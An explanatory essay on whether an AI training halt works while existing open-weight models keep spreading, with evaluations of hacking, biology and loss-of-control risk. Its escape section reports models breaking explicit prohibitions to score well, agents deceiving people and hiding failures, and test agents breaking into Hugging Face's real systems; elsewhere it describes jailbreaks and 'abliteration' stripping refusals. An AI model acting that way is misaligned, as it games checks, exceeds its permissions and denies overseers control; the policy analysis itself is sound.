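# Stopping the AI frontier versus stopping the spread of existing capabilities

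## What a halt would stop and what it would leave alone

An AI halt is a binding stop to training general AI models more capable than those that exist when it begins. Campaign groups, some researchers and a few members of the US Congress want one, mostly because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control such AI. During a halt, people could keep using the chatbots and coding assistants they already have.

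Advocates of a halt distinguish the advance of the *frontier* from the *spread* of existing capabilities. The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. Existing capabilities spread to more people and states through release, copying, theft or imitation. Critics often object that a halt comes too late, because developers have already published powerful models that anyone can download and nobody can take back. Advocates reply that these critics confuse the two. In their view, existing capabilities can keep spreading as long as the frontier stops advancing, and advancing it takes large numbers of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers.

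How good that reply is depends a lot on what a model physically is.

### What a model is, and what it costs to make and to run

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training produces these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this trillions of times. Post-training then trains the same model further, either on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the program strengthens whatever led the model to succeed at a task.

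Inference is simply running the finished model to get an answer. It leaves the weights as they are, and so does cleverer prompting. The most detailed proposal for a halt draws its legal line at the same place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and they leave prompting out of the methods they restrict. (They work at the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.)

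The usual measure of training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token (a fragment of text, often a short word), because the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. Training takes about six, since the program must also work backwards through the model to find out how much each weight contributed to the error. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text, that gives:

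- Training: 6 FLOP × 10¹¹ weights × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 FLOP × 10¹¹ weights × 10³ tokens = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

The training takes as much computation as thirty billion answers. These are round numbers for illustration, but they are realistic. Scher and colleagues list the training of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip whose speed is the standard unit of computing capacity (hence "H100-equivalent"), performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that rate, one H100 would do the arithmetic for the answer in under half a second and for the training in about 380 years, so developers train on thousands of chips at once.

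A company with hundreds of millions of users fills whole data centres with inference, but someone who wants a working copy for private use needs only a machine with enough memory to hold the weights. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September 2026 column in Hindustan Times, puts the hardware for an advanced Chinese model at $300,000 and predicts that the price will fall soon. Less capable models run on much cheaper hardware. *OpenAI and Anthropic Both Lost Control of Their AI in July* (Rachelandthecity, 2026) describes running several of them on a PC bought for games.

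Open-weight models are ones whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download and run. Publication is irreversible because every copy is perfect and works without any contact with the developer, who can't turn it off. A government can order websites to take the file down, but it can't delete the copies already on private disks, and one surviving copy is enough to make more.

### Three classes of model

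On the day a halt begins, models fall into three classes according to where their weights are.

Published models are on an unknown number of disks around the world. A halt would leave them there.

Held models are ones that a developer has trained but whose weights it keeps to itself. Many are in heavy public use. A customer of OpenAI's Astra, for example, sends a question to a server and gets an answer back without ever receiving the weights. Other held models are available only inside the company. In either case, the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can still withdraw the model, limit who uses it, or delete it.

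A halt would stop the models that nobody has trained yet, which have no weights to copy or steal.

A model can exist without being released, a distinction that much of the public argument misses. The Hindustan Times columnist reports that since April 2026 the leading labs have advertised that they are holding back research models as too dangerous to release. The columnist also reports that since June the US executive branch has reviewed proposed releases, and that it was heavy-handed with Anthropic's Mythos 5. That model already counted towards the frontier when it was reviewed, but officials could still decide whether to allow its release only because Anthropic controlled the weights.

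The gap between the two classes of existing model may be large. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, judges that the labs' internal models are far ahead of the open-weight ones, both in general ability and at AI research, and that the distance is probably growing. (The writer works at a company that serves open-weight models, and says so.)

If a rule only forbids training, a developer could publish its best unreleased model the next day, or thieves could steal and publish it. The capabilities in general circulation could therefore keep rising for some time after the frontier had stopped, up to the level of the best model anyone had trained. Advocates of a halt who call existing models tolerable must either accept the unreleased ones too or add rules on release and security, which are not part of a halt itself. A developer partway through a training run when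 the halt began would already have a usable intermediate version, and a treaty would have to settle whether finishing the run counts as new training.

### The objection, and the reply in five premises

Critics of a halt argue that the weights are already out, that anyone can run or alter them, and that no treaty can reach the copies. *The Perils of Pausing AI* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026) calls the "pausers" "already too late". It quotes Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who says of anyone who gets hold of an open-weight hacking model that "no one is able to prevent them from using it." Mallaby still wants a treaty, but the article argues that his own remark defeats his case, because Chinese hackers have already used a program of this kind against Taiwanese government websites. On this view, a halt would bind law-abiding developers, whose newer models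 could help defenders find and repair weaknesses, while attackers kept everything they had. A Hindustan Times columnist adds that people around the world are advancing AI in ways the United States can't control, so American labs have to continue, if only to understand what is coming. Rachelandthecity accepts that the danger is real but thinks AI is the only way out of it.

That case rests on two claims. The first, that nobody can recall a published model, is true, and advocates of a halt say so themselves. They deny the second, that people everywhere can go on *advancing* the technology whatever governments do. The Free Beacon's writer is worried about hacking with tools that already exist, which a halt on training would not stop, while the advocates are worried about a system that doesn't exist yet. They see the permanence of publication as a reason to hurry, since a dangerous model couldn't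 be recalled either once it reached the public.

Spelled out, their reply rests on five premises:

1. Existing models, however widely people copy them, do not cause the harm that the halt is there to prevent.
2. Nobody can make those models much more capable without a large training run.
3. Governments can keep limits on training effective as algorithms improve.
4. Inspectors can locate the chips that such training needs and check what their owners do with them.
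5. The states that matter would take part, and would stay in.

The conclusion that a halt can work even though existing models remain in circulation depends on all of these premises. The easiest way to see why is to remove them one at a time.

If premise 1 is false, and someone could cause the catastrophe just by running a model already on thousands of disks, then stopping training would come too late, as the critics say. Scher and colleagues accept this. They write that if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive measures. Because inference can need so little hardware, that might mean monitoring fairly ordinary computers. But premise 1 is only that existing models can't cause the particular disaster that would justify a halt, so it could be true even if they help hackers or fraudsters.

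Without premise 2, a group with modest equipment could download a published model, train it a little further and pass the old frontier without doing anything large enough for an inspector to notice. The advocates reply that small changes will happen and nobody can stop them, but that these changes will add little capability. This is an empirical prediction, and it also has to hold for gains that involve no training, such as those from letting a model work on a problem for longer or giving it better tools.

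Premise 3 is about time. Proposals for a halt usually rely on a training limit, a legal maximum on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer FLOP, and the yearly factor by which the requirement falls is known as algorithmic progress. An unchanged limit that stops dangerous models this year will therefore permit them in some later year. Governments could lower the limit over time to offset better algorithms, which is called a declining limit, or they could restrict the research itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement includes restrictions on research for this reason. If neither remedy works, the halt will eventually stop preventing dangerous models even if everyone complies with it.

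Without premise 4, a halt is only a promise. MIRI concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so it turns to hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book If Anyone Builds It argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, rely on the same fact. In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that governments can shut off the chip supply at the source, but won't always be able to. Besides finding the chips, inspectors must tell permitted inference from forbidden training, perhaps with the help of hardware-enabled controls, which are functions built into a chip or its server that report or restrict where and how it is used.

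Finally, premise 5 fails if a state with enough chips stays outside, or signs and later leaves, because the frontier then advances there. How much warning the others get depends on the breakout time, which is how long that state would need to train a prohibited model after deciding to go ahead. The critics' most familiar argument is about this premise and has nothing to do with published weights. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes it as the worry that nobody could sustain a pause while the US and China desperately fear falling behind each other. "The states that matter" need not mean every state. In a separate post, MIRI's governance team argues that a coalition could do without complete worldwide adoption if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

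Problems with one premise make the others less likely to hold. Better algorithms (premise 3) reduce the number of chips that a dangerous run needs, so inspectors must find smaller and smaller clusters (premise 4), and states are unlikely to stay in an agreement whose terms they can't check (premise 5). But the premises don't have to hold forever for a halt to be worth something. If all five held for five years, the halt would last five years. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they plan for decades.

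A critic can refute the argument by showing that any one premise on the list is false. Powerful models are already on people's hard drives, but that is compatible with every premise. It becomes an objection if the critic also claims that those models could cause a catastrophe, or that their owners could modify them to do so with few resources.

### Where the reply comes from

Parts of the reply date from the first prominent call for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days, explained that the pause did not extend to "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market." The case for a six-month pause depends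 little on the later premises, because algorithms don't improve much in half a year and the institute could say that rivals would not have time to catch up.

Holden Karnofsky's version, also from 2023, was much more demanding. Karnofsky then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, Anthropic's president. If everyone shared his view of the risks, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on three kinds of work: general enhancement of AI "beyond the current state of the art", building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and algorithmic innovations that would contribute significantly to such enhancement. The first item would stop advances beyond the frontier but leave existing capabilities alone. The other two are meant to keep that limit effective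 and correspond roughly to premises 4 and 3, respectively.

He didn't claim that anyone would get this. Although he gave one of the clearest early statements of the position, he had real doubts about premise 2. He said he was unsure whether a partial pause would do good. He worried, for example, about a temporary ban on large training runs while chips, algorithms and post-training kept improving, because progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He also found it hard to rule out that better post-training could make models of the time catastrophically dangerous.

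Campaigners have been less hesitant. According to the *FAQ* of PauseAI, a volunteer movement, almost all existing AI would stay legal under the group's proposals, and current models are not an existential threat. The second claim answers a question about GPT-4, so it can't establish whether the models of 2026 are a threat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, the supporter of a pause likewise says that China and the United States would slow the training of new models but could both continue inference on the ones people use now.

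The fullest version is the draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues, which they say would halt dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications." Monitored data centres could go on running old models. They say it isn't feasible to prevent people from using open-weight models, but it is feasible to prevent large modifications. Their draft therefore classes any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and sets a lower limit for it than for training a new model. Otherwise a developer could take the strongest existing model and use a new model's full training allowance to improve it. As of August 2025, they wrote, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone.

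In 2026 danielms argued that the necessary step is to stop frontier development, and that this "does not require banning open weight models". According to danielms, those models are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and the labs that trail the frontier lack the computing power to use them for that purpose.

Not everyone who wants a halt accepts this. Some activists demand that governments destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 falls somewhere in between. It would pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The summary of the bill, the Office of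 Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the ban extends to deployment. Under that wording, an existing model could be illegal to deploy because of what somebody might turn it into.

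## Whether today's models are already too dangerous to leave in circulation

Whether premise 1 holds depends on which disaster a halt is meant to prevent. People could misuse a model to do harm on a huge scale, such as by shutting down hospitals and power grids or making a pathogen. Or an AI system could escape human control and act against people without anyone telling it to. Scher and colleagues worry about both, but loss of control is the main reason for their treaty. They think humanity could probably survive the worst misuse, while AI that can permanently disempower people would plausibly lead to extinction.

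A model may be capable enough for misuse long before it is capable enough to escape human control. A criminal gang already has a goal, money and patience, and needs the model only for the skills its members lack. An escaped model would have to spend months or years finding computers to run on and keeping people from switching it off. If premise 1 fails, it will probably fail on misuse first, and most of the measurements are also about misuse.

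### When the reply expires

Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone. This would avoid having to control inference too. They also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that could automate much of AI research, since such a model might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for restrictions on hardware.

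The reply therefore depends on when a halt begins. Let T be the date on which some developer finishes training the first model of either kind, and let L be the time open-weight developers then need to catch up. If a halt begins before T, governments don't need to restrict inference. If it begins between T and T + L, the dangerous model is still on its developer's servers, so governments have to guard those servers and decide who may use them, but they don't need to restrict private computers. If it begins after T + L, the weights of such a model are already public, and a limit on training does not reduce that danger.

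Nobody knows T in advance. Scher and colleagues want conservative limits because, they argue, the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. T may be unclear even in hindsight, since users keep discovering what a model can do after its developer has finished training it. T also depends on what counts as catastrophic. A model that let a small group kill a million people would surely meet Scher and colleagues' condition, but humanity would survive, so someone who wants a halt only to prevent extinction can put T later.

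### Attacks on computer networks

The best measurements concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes a test on this network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

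Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

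The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders put in a path of weaknesses that leads to the end. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore take a completed run to show only that a model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

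Many small systems are weakly defended, though, and attempts are cheap. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. At those prices, an attacker can afford to fail most of the time. This would probably lead to a lot of ransomware in clinics, schools and town halls, which is bad but much less severe than the disaster a halt is meant to prevent.

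OpenAI has made a stronger claim about a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scale of dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of that framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's range has no hardened targets. The framework addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

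If OpenAI has classified Astra correctly, T may already have passed for cyberattacks. OpenAI is judging its own product, and it has reasons both to advertise the model's power and to err on the side of caution, but outside testing is consistent with its classification. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios in tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. OpenAI has responded by controlling inference, so the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests and only selected users get the full capabilities. While the weights stay on OpenAI's servers, the inference controls that Scher and colleagues' condition requires would mean supervising one company, which is much less invasive than monitoring everyone's computers.

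### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology matters more to premise 1 than hacking does, because a country can't undo an epidemic the way it can rebuild its computer systems. The models' test results look alarming. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They first reached AISI's expert baseline on the open-ended questions in 2024, and have since scored up to 60% above it.

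Making a virus also takes hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do that work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core of the workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

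The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect on completion. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with no help at all or with more than a doubling of a novice's chances.

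The trial is the best evidence for premise 1 on biology, but it tested the models of mid-2025. Open-weight models probably reached that level by early 2026, so the result applies fairly well to what was in circulation then. It doesn't cover the much stronger models of autumn 2026, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable trial. Nor does it cover trained biologists, who already have the hands-on laboratory skills that the novices lacked. Refusals offer little protection. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison, and noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can bypass its safeguards.

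### Escape from human control

Many models disobey in small ways. In one test, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, from outputting code it had memorised in training. The model repeatedly used memorised code anyway to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, in contrast to incidents at American companies.

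The most serious American incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI held the models' weights and moved to contain the agents once it found out, so the failure of control was temporary. The kind of escape that Scher and colleagues fear would require copies of the weights on computers the developer can't reach, and a system able to keep them running against determined opposition.

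With an open-weight model, half of that is already done, and any user can start the model with instructions to spread and survive. Today's published models apparently aren't competent enough to do this for long, which is what protects people. Premise 1 therefore looks sounder here than it does for hacking, but this protection weakens as each new generation of open-weight models becomes more competent.

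### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In May 2026, Epoch AI, which scores models on a common index of general capability, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for 2025 models. It gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the network range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such ranges. It also warned that these figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat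 the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July. On average it reached only step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also ran it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits, meaning code that uses a software flaw to do something the attacker wants. The benchmark covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

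In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company thought the model was so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 in 410 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). The difference is too small to rank the two models.

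On this test, an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in restrictions on open weights, but others have reached broadly similar conclusions. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited.

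Building exploits is only one part of an attack, and GLM-5.3 did less well on longer operations. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model but far below Astra's nine of ten on a similar but not identical set. Memorisation may also make GLM-5.3 look more capable than it is. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. Irregular had also seen this in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison, but real targets with private code could be harder for both.

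Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and GLM-5.3 has no such protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals by "abliteration", which finds the pattern inside a model that goes with refusing and edits it out of the weights. The altered model could still do most of its normal work.

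eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training. This claim gives some reason to doubt premise 2.

### Two months with GLM-5.3 in public

Several prominent people had predicted what would happen if a model like Mythos Preview got out. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. If he was right, premise 1 is doubtful, because a model close to Mythos Preview is now on private disks around the world.

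Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks he was wrong to argue that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes that earlier argument. He had expected more security incidents but no step change, and had pointed out as evidence that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have happened.

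A few weeks later a wave of critical flaws in widely used software came to light, which people began to call Black October, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected a theft of billions. Lambert now says he is nervous, but he largely stands by his view. So far he sees technology companies having to work much harder, but not public infrastructure going down. He also stresses how many things must go right for an attacker. The Firefox exploit, for instance, is useless until someone lures victims to the page.

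Two months is a short trial, because criminals need time to build tools around a new model and intruders may stay hidden in a network for a long time before doing damage. It is also unclear how much of Black October involved open-weight models. Still, the strongest predictions implied chaos soon after release, and that hasn't happened. Anyone who agrees with Lambert that current models are a manageable nuisance supports, perhaps unintentionally, the first premise of the argument for a halt.

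### If governments declared a halt today

If the halt began at the end of October 2026, the public would still have GLM-5.3, which can build exploits; Kimi K3, which occasionally succeeds against a weakly defended network; and models that answer biology questions with few refusals. Astra, the later versions of Mythos and any unannounced models would remain on their developers' servers.

If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, one with Astra's September abilities would appear between January and April 2027 without a halt. A halt on frontier progress alone might not prevent this, because a developer who is behind could still train a model that matches Astra without surpassing it, and publish it. A training limit well below the size of today's largest runs would make that much harder, and the Plan A proposal would ban all new open-weight models.

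The held models could also be stolen. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk and can be copied over a one-gigabit connection in a little more than two hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, lists 38 ways attackers might get such a file, including bribery, break-ins and attacks on the software that developers buy from others, and concludes that protection against the most capable states was not yet achievable. The Hugging Face incident suggests that a model that is good at hacking and runs inside the developer's own network might also copy itself out. A thief would get the model without the filters that the developer runs on its servers. CAISI and AISI switch those filters off when they test American models, so the test scores are a fair guide to what a stolen copy could do.

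A halt would make models more attractive to steal. While the frontier advances, a stolen model is out of date within a year, but during a halt it would stay among the best in the world. The developer would also have to protect it for much longer. Nobody knows the real chance of theft, but if it were 5% a year, for illustration, it would come to 23% over five years and 64% over the two-decade halt that Scher and colleagues are prepared for. Governments could lower the risk by cutting the number of copies, limiting how much data can leave a server, or deleting the most dangerous models, and a halt would give them time to do this. Companies would probably resist deletion because they would lose a product that people pay for.

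### Whether defenders gain from a fixed target

Advocates of a halt add that it would help defenders deal with models already released, even though it can't recall them. Defenders now get a few months between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one, and by then the next capability is on its way. If frontier development stopped, they could address the harms that a known set of models can cause, without new models adding to them.

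For software this is a good argument. A given model can find only a limited number of the flaws in a given program, and each repair removes one of them. Defenders can also use the same tools as attackers, or better ones. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Under a halt, those organisations could keep using the held models, possibly for years, against attackers who had only the published ones. This weakens the Washington Free Beacon's objection that a halt would deprive defenders of newer models, since defenders need models that are better than the attackers' models. They would keep that advantage only if nobody stole the weights.

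Repairing a flaw protects only the users who install the repair. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. It combined them into an exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Attackers can thus use each published repair to work out how to attack people who haven't yet updated. Browsers mostly update themselves within days, but the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and in the software of network-connected devices, and much of that equipment goes years without an update or never gets one. New programs also bring new flaws. If AI capabilities stop advancing, the backlog of exploitable flaws will shrink, probably slowly, and some will remain until owners replace the machines.

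Scher and colleagues don't expect defence to solve the whole problem. They think it may eventually be possible to harden all critical computer systems, though probably only after a period in which attackers have the advantage. They name biological weapons as a possible case where attack stays cheap and defence is infeasibly difficult. Vaccines, stocks of masks, cleaner indoor air and monitoring of DNA orders would all help, but they take years and a great deal of money, and a halt wouldn't fund any of them. A halt would stop new models from giving would-be attackers better advice, but the published models would still be available, and people could use the whole halt to learn how to get more out of them.

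## How far an existing model can be improved without a large training run

Premise 2 is the prediction that people who keep a published model through a halt won't make it much more capable, whether they train it a little further, give it better tools, let it work longer on each question or use it to do AI research.

### A common unit for improvements

Improvements are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different tests, and ten more points in maths may not mean the same as ten more in coding. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training FLOP would have had to increase to give the same improvement.

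To calculate the gain from a technique, researchers take a model trained with C FLOP, apply the technique and record the new score. They then estimate C′, the training FLOP needed to reach that score without the technique. The gain is C′/C. If giving a calculator and a search engine to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP raises its score as much as training it with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have, the gain is 5.

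"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures a technique's gain by how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Teaching a model to use a handful of tools produced a gain of more than 20 on some tests and took about 0.1% of the computing used in the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many tests and required no training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing. Gains varied greatly by subject. Cleaner training data combined with a majority vote among many answers produced a gain of more than 2,000 on two maths tests but only a little over 6 on two broader tests of science and technology.

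Davidson and colleagues made these rough estimates from other researchers' published results, for models from 2023 and earlier. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with twenty times the FLOP, because more training helps with nearly everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The gains also can't safely be multiplied together, since nobody knew how much the techniques would add in combination.

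In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same unit to measure the gain from a much more general technique, reasoning training. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the ordinary model it probably came from, and found a gain of about 9 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, its central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. The additional training probably came to less than 20% of the original training.

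Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the growth of frontier training compute at about four times a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain is equivalent to roughly 20 months of growth, and developers got it for a small fraction of the cost. They can't get it again, because the leading models of 2026 already have reasoning training. Premise 2 depends on how much improvement is still to come, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of that.

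### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is post-training on a small, chosen set of good answers. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. It often seems to bring out abilities the model already has. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which improved its instruction-following as much as increasing its training compute more than 3,900 times would have, but did not improve its results on many other language tests.

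In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts rather than from answers people have written, so it can arrive at methods that were in nobody's examples. This costs more than training on written answers because the model has to generate the attempts. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch estimates that this stage took about 2 trillion tokens, 6 × 10²³ FLOP and $1 million. That is about a fifth of what DeepSeek had spent on pre-training the underlying model.

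In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on post-training instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model, and used less training compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.3 differs from its predecessor only in post-training.

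So developers can move the frontier without a new pre-training run, and a halt would have to cover at least some of what happens after pre-training. This doesn't refute premise 2, because post-training on this scale can itself be a large training run, which a law can limit.

### What fits under the post-training limit

Scher and colleagues would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for training a new model. The lower limit is meant for existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of these had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Post-training that used between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would need approval from inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

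For a model whose main run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much as gpt-oss-120B's, the limit of 10²³ FLOP is 0.02% of that run. That much extra pre-training would make no noticeable difference, but a developer can choose post-training data much more carefully. At six FLOP per weight per token, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 170 billion tokens, or 17 million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each. With reinforcement learning, the developer could train on fewer solutions, because generating the attempts also takes compute.

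Epoch AI's estimates give some idea of what developers have achieved with budgets of this size:

- DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit six times over.
- Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10²³ FLOP, right at the limit, and its scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1.
- Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under a thousandth of the limit, and still had impressive scores.

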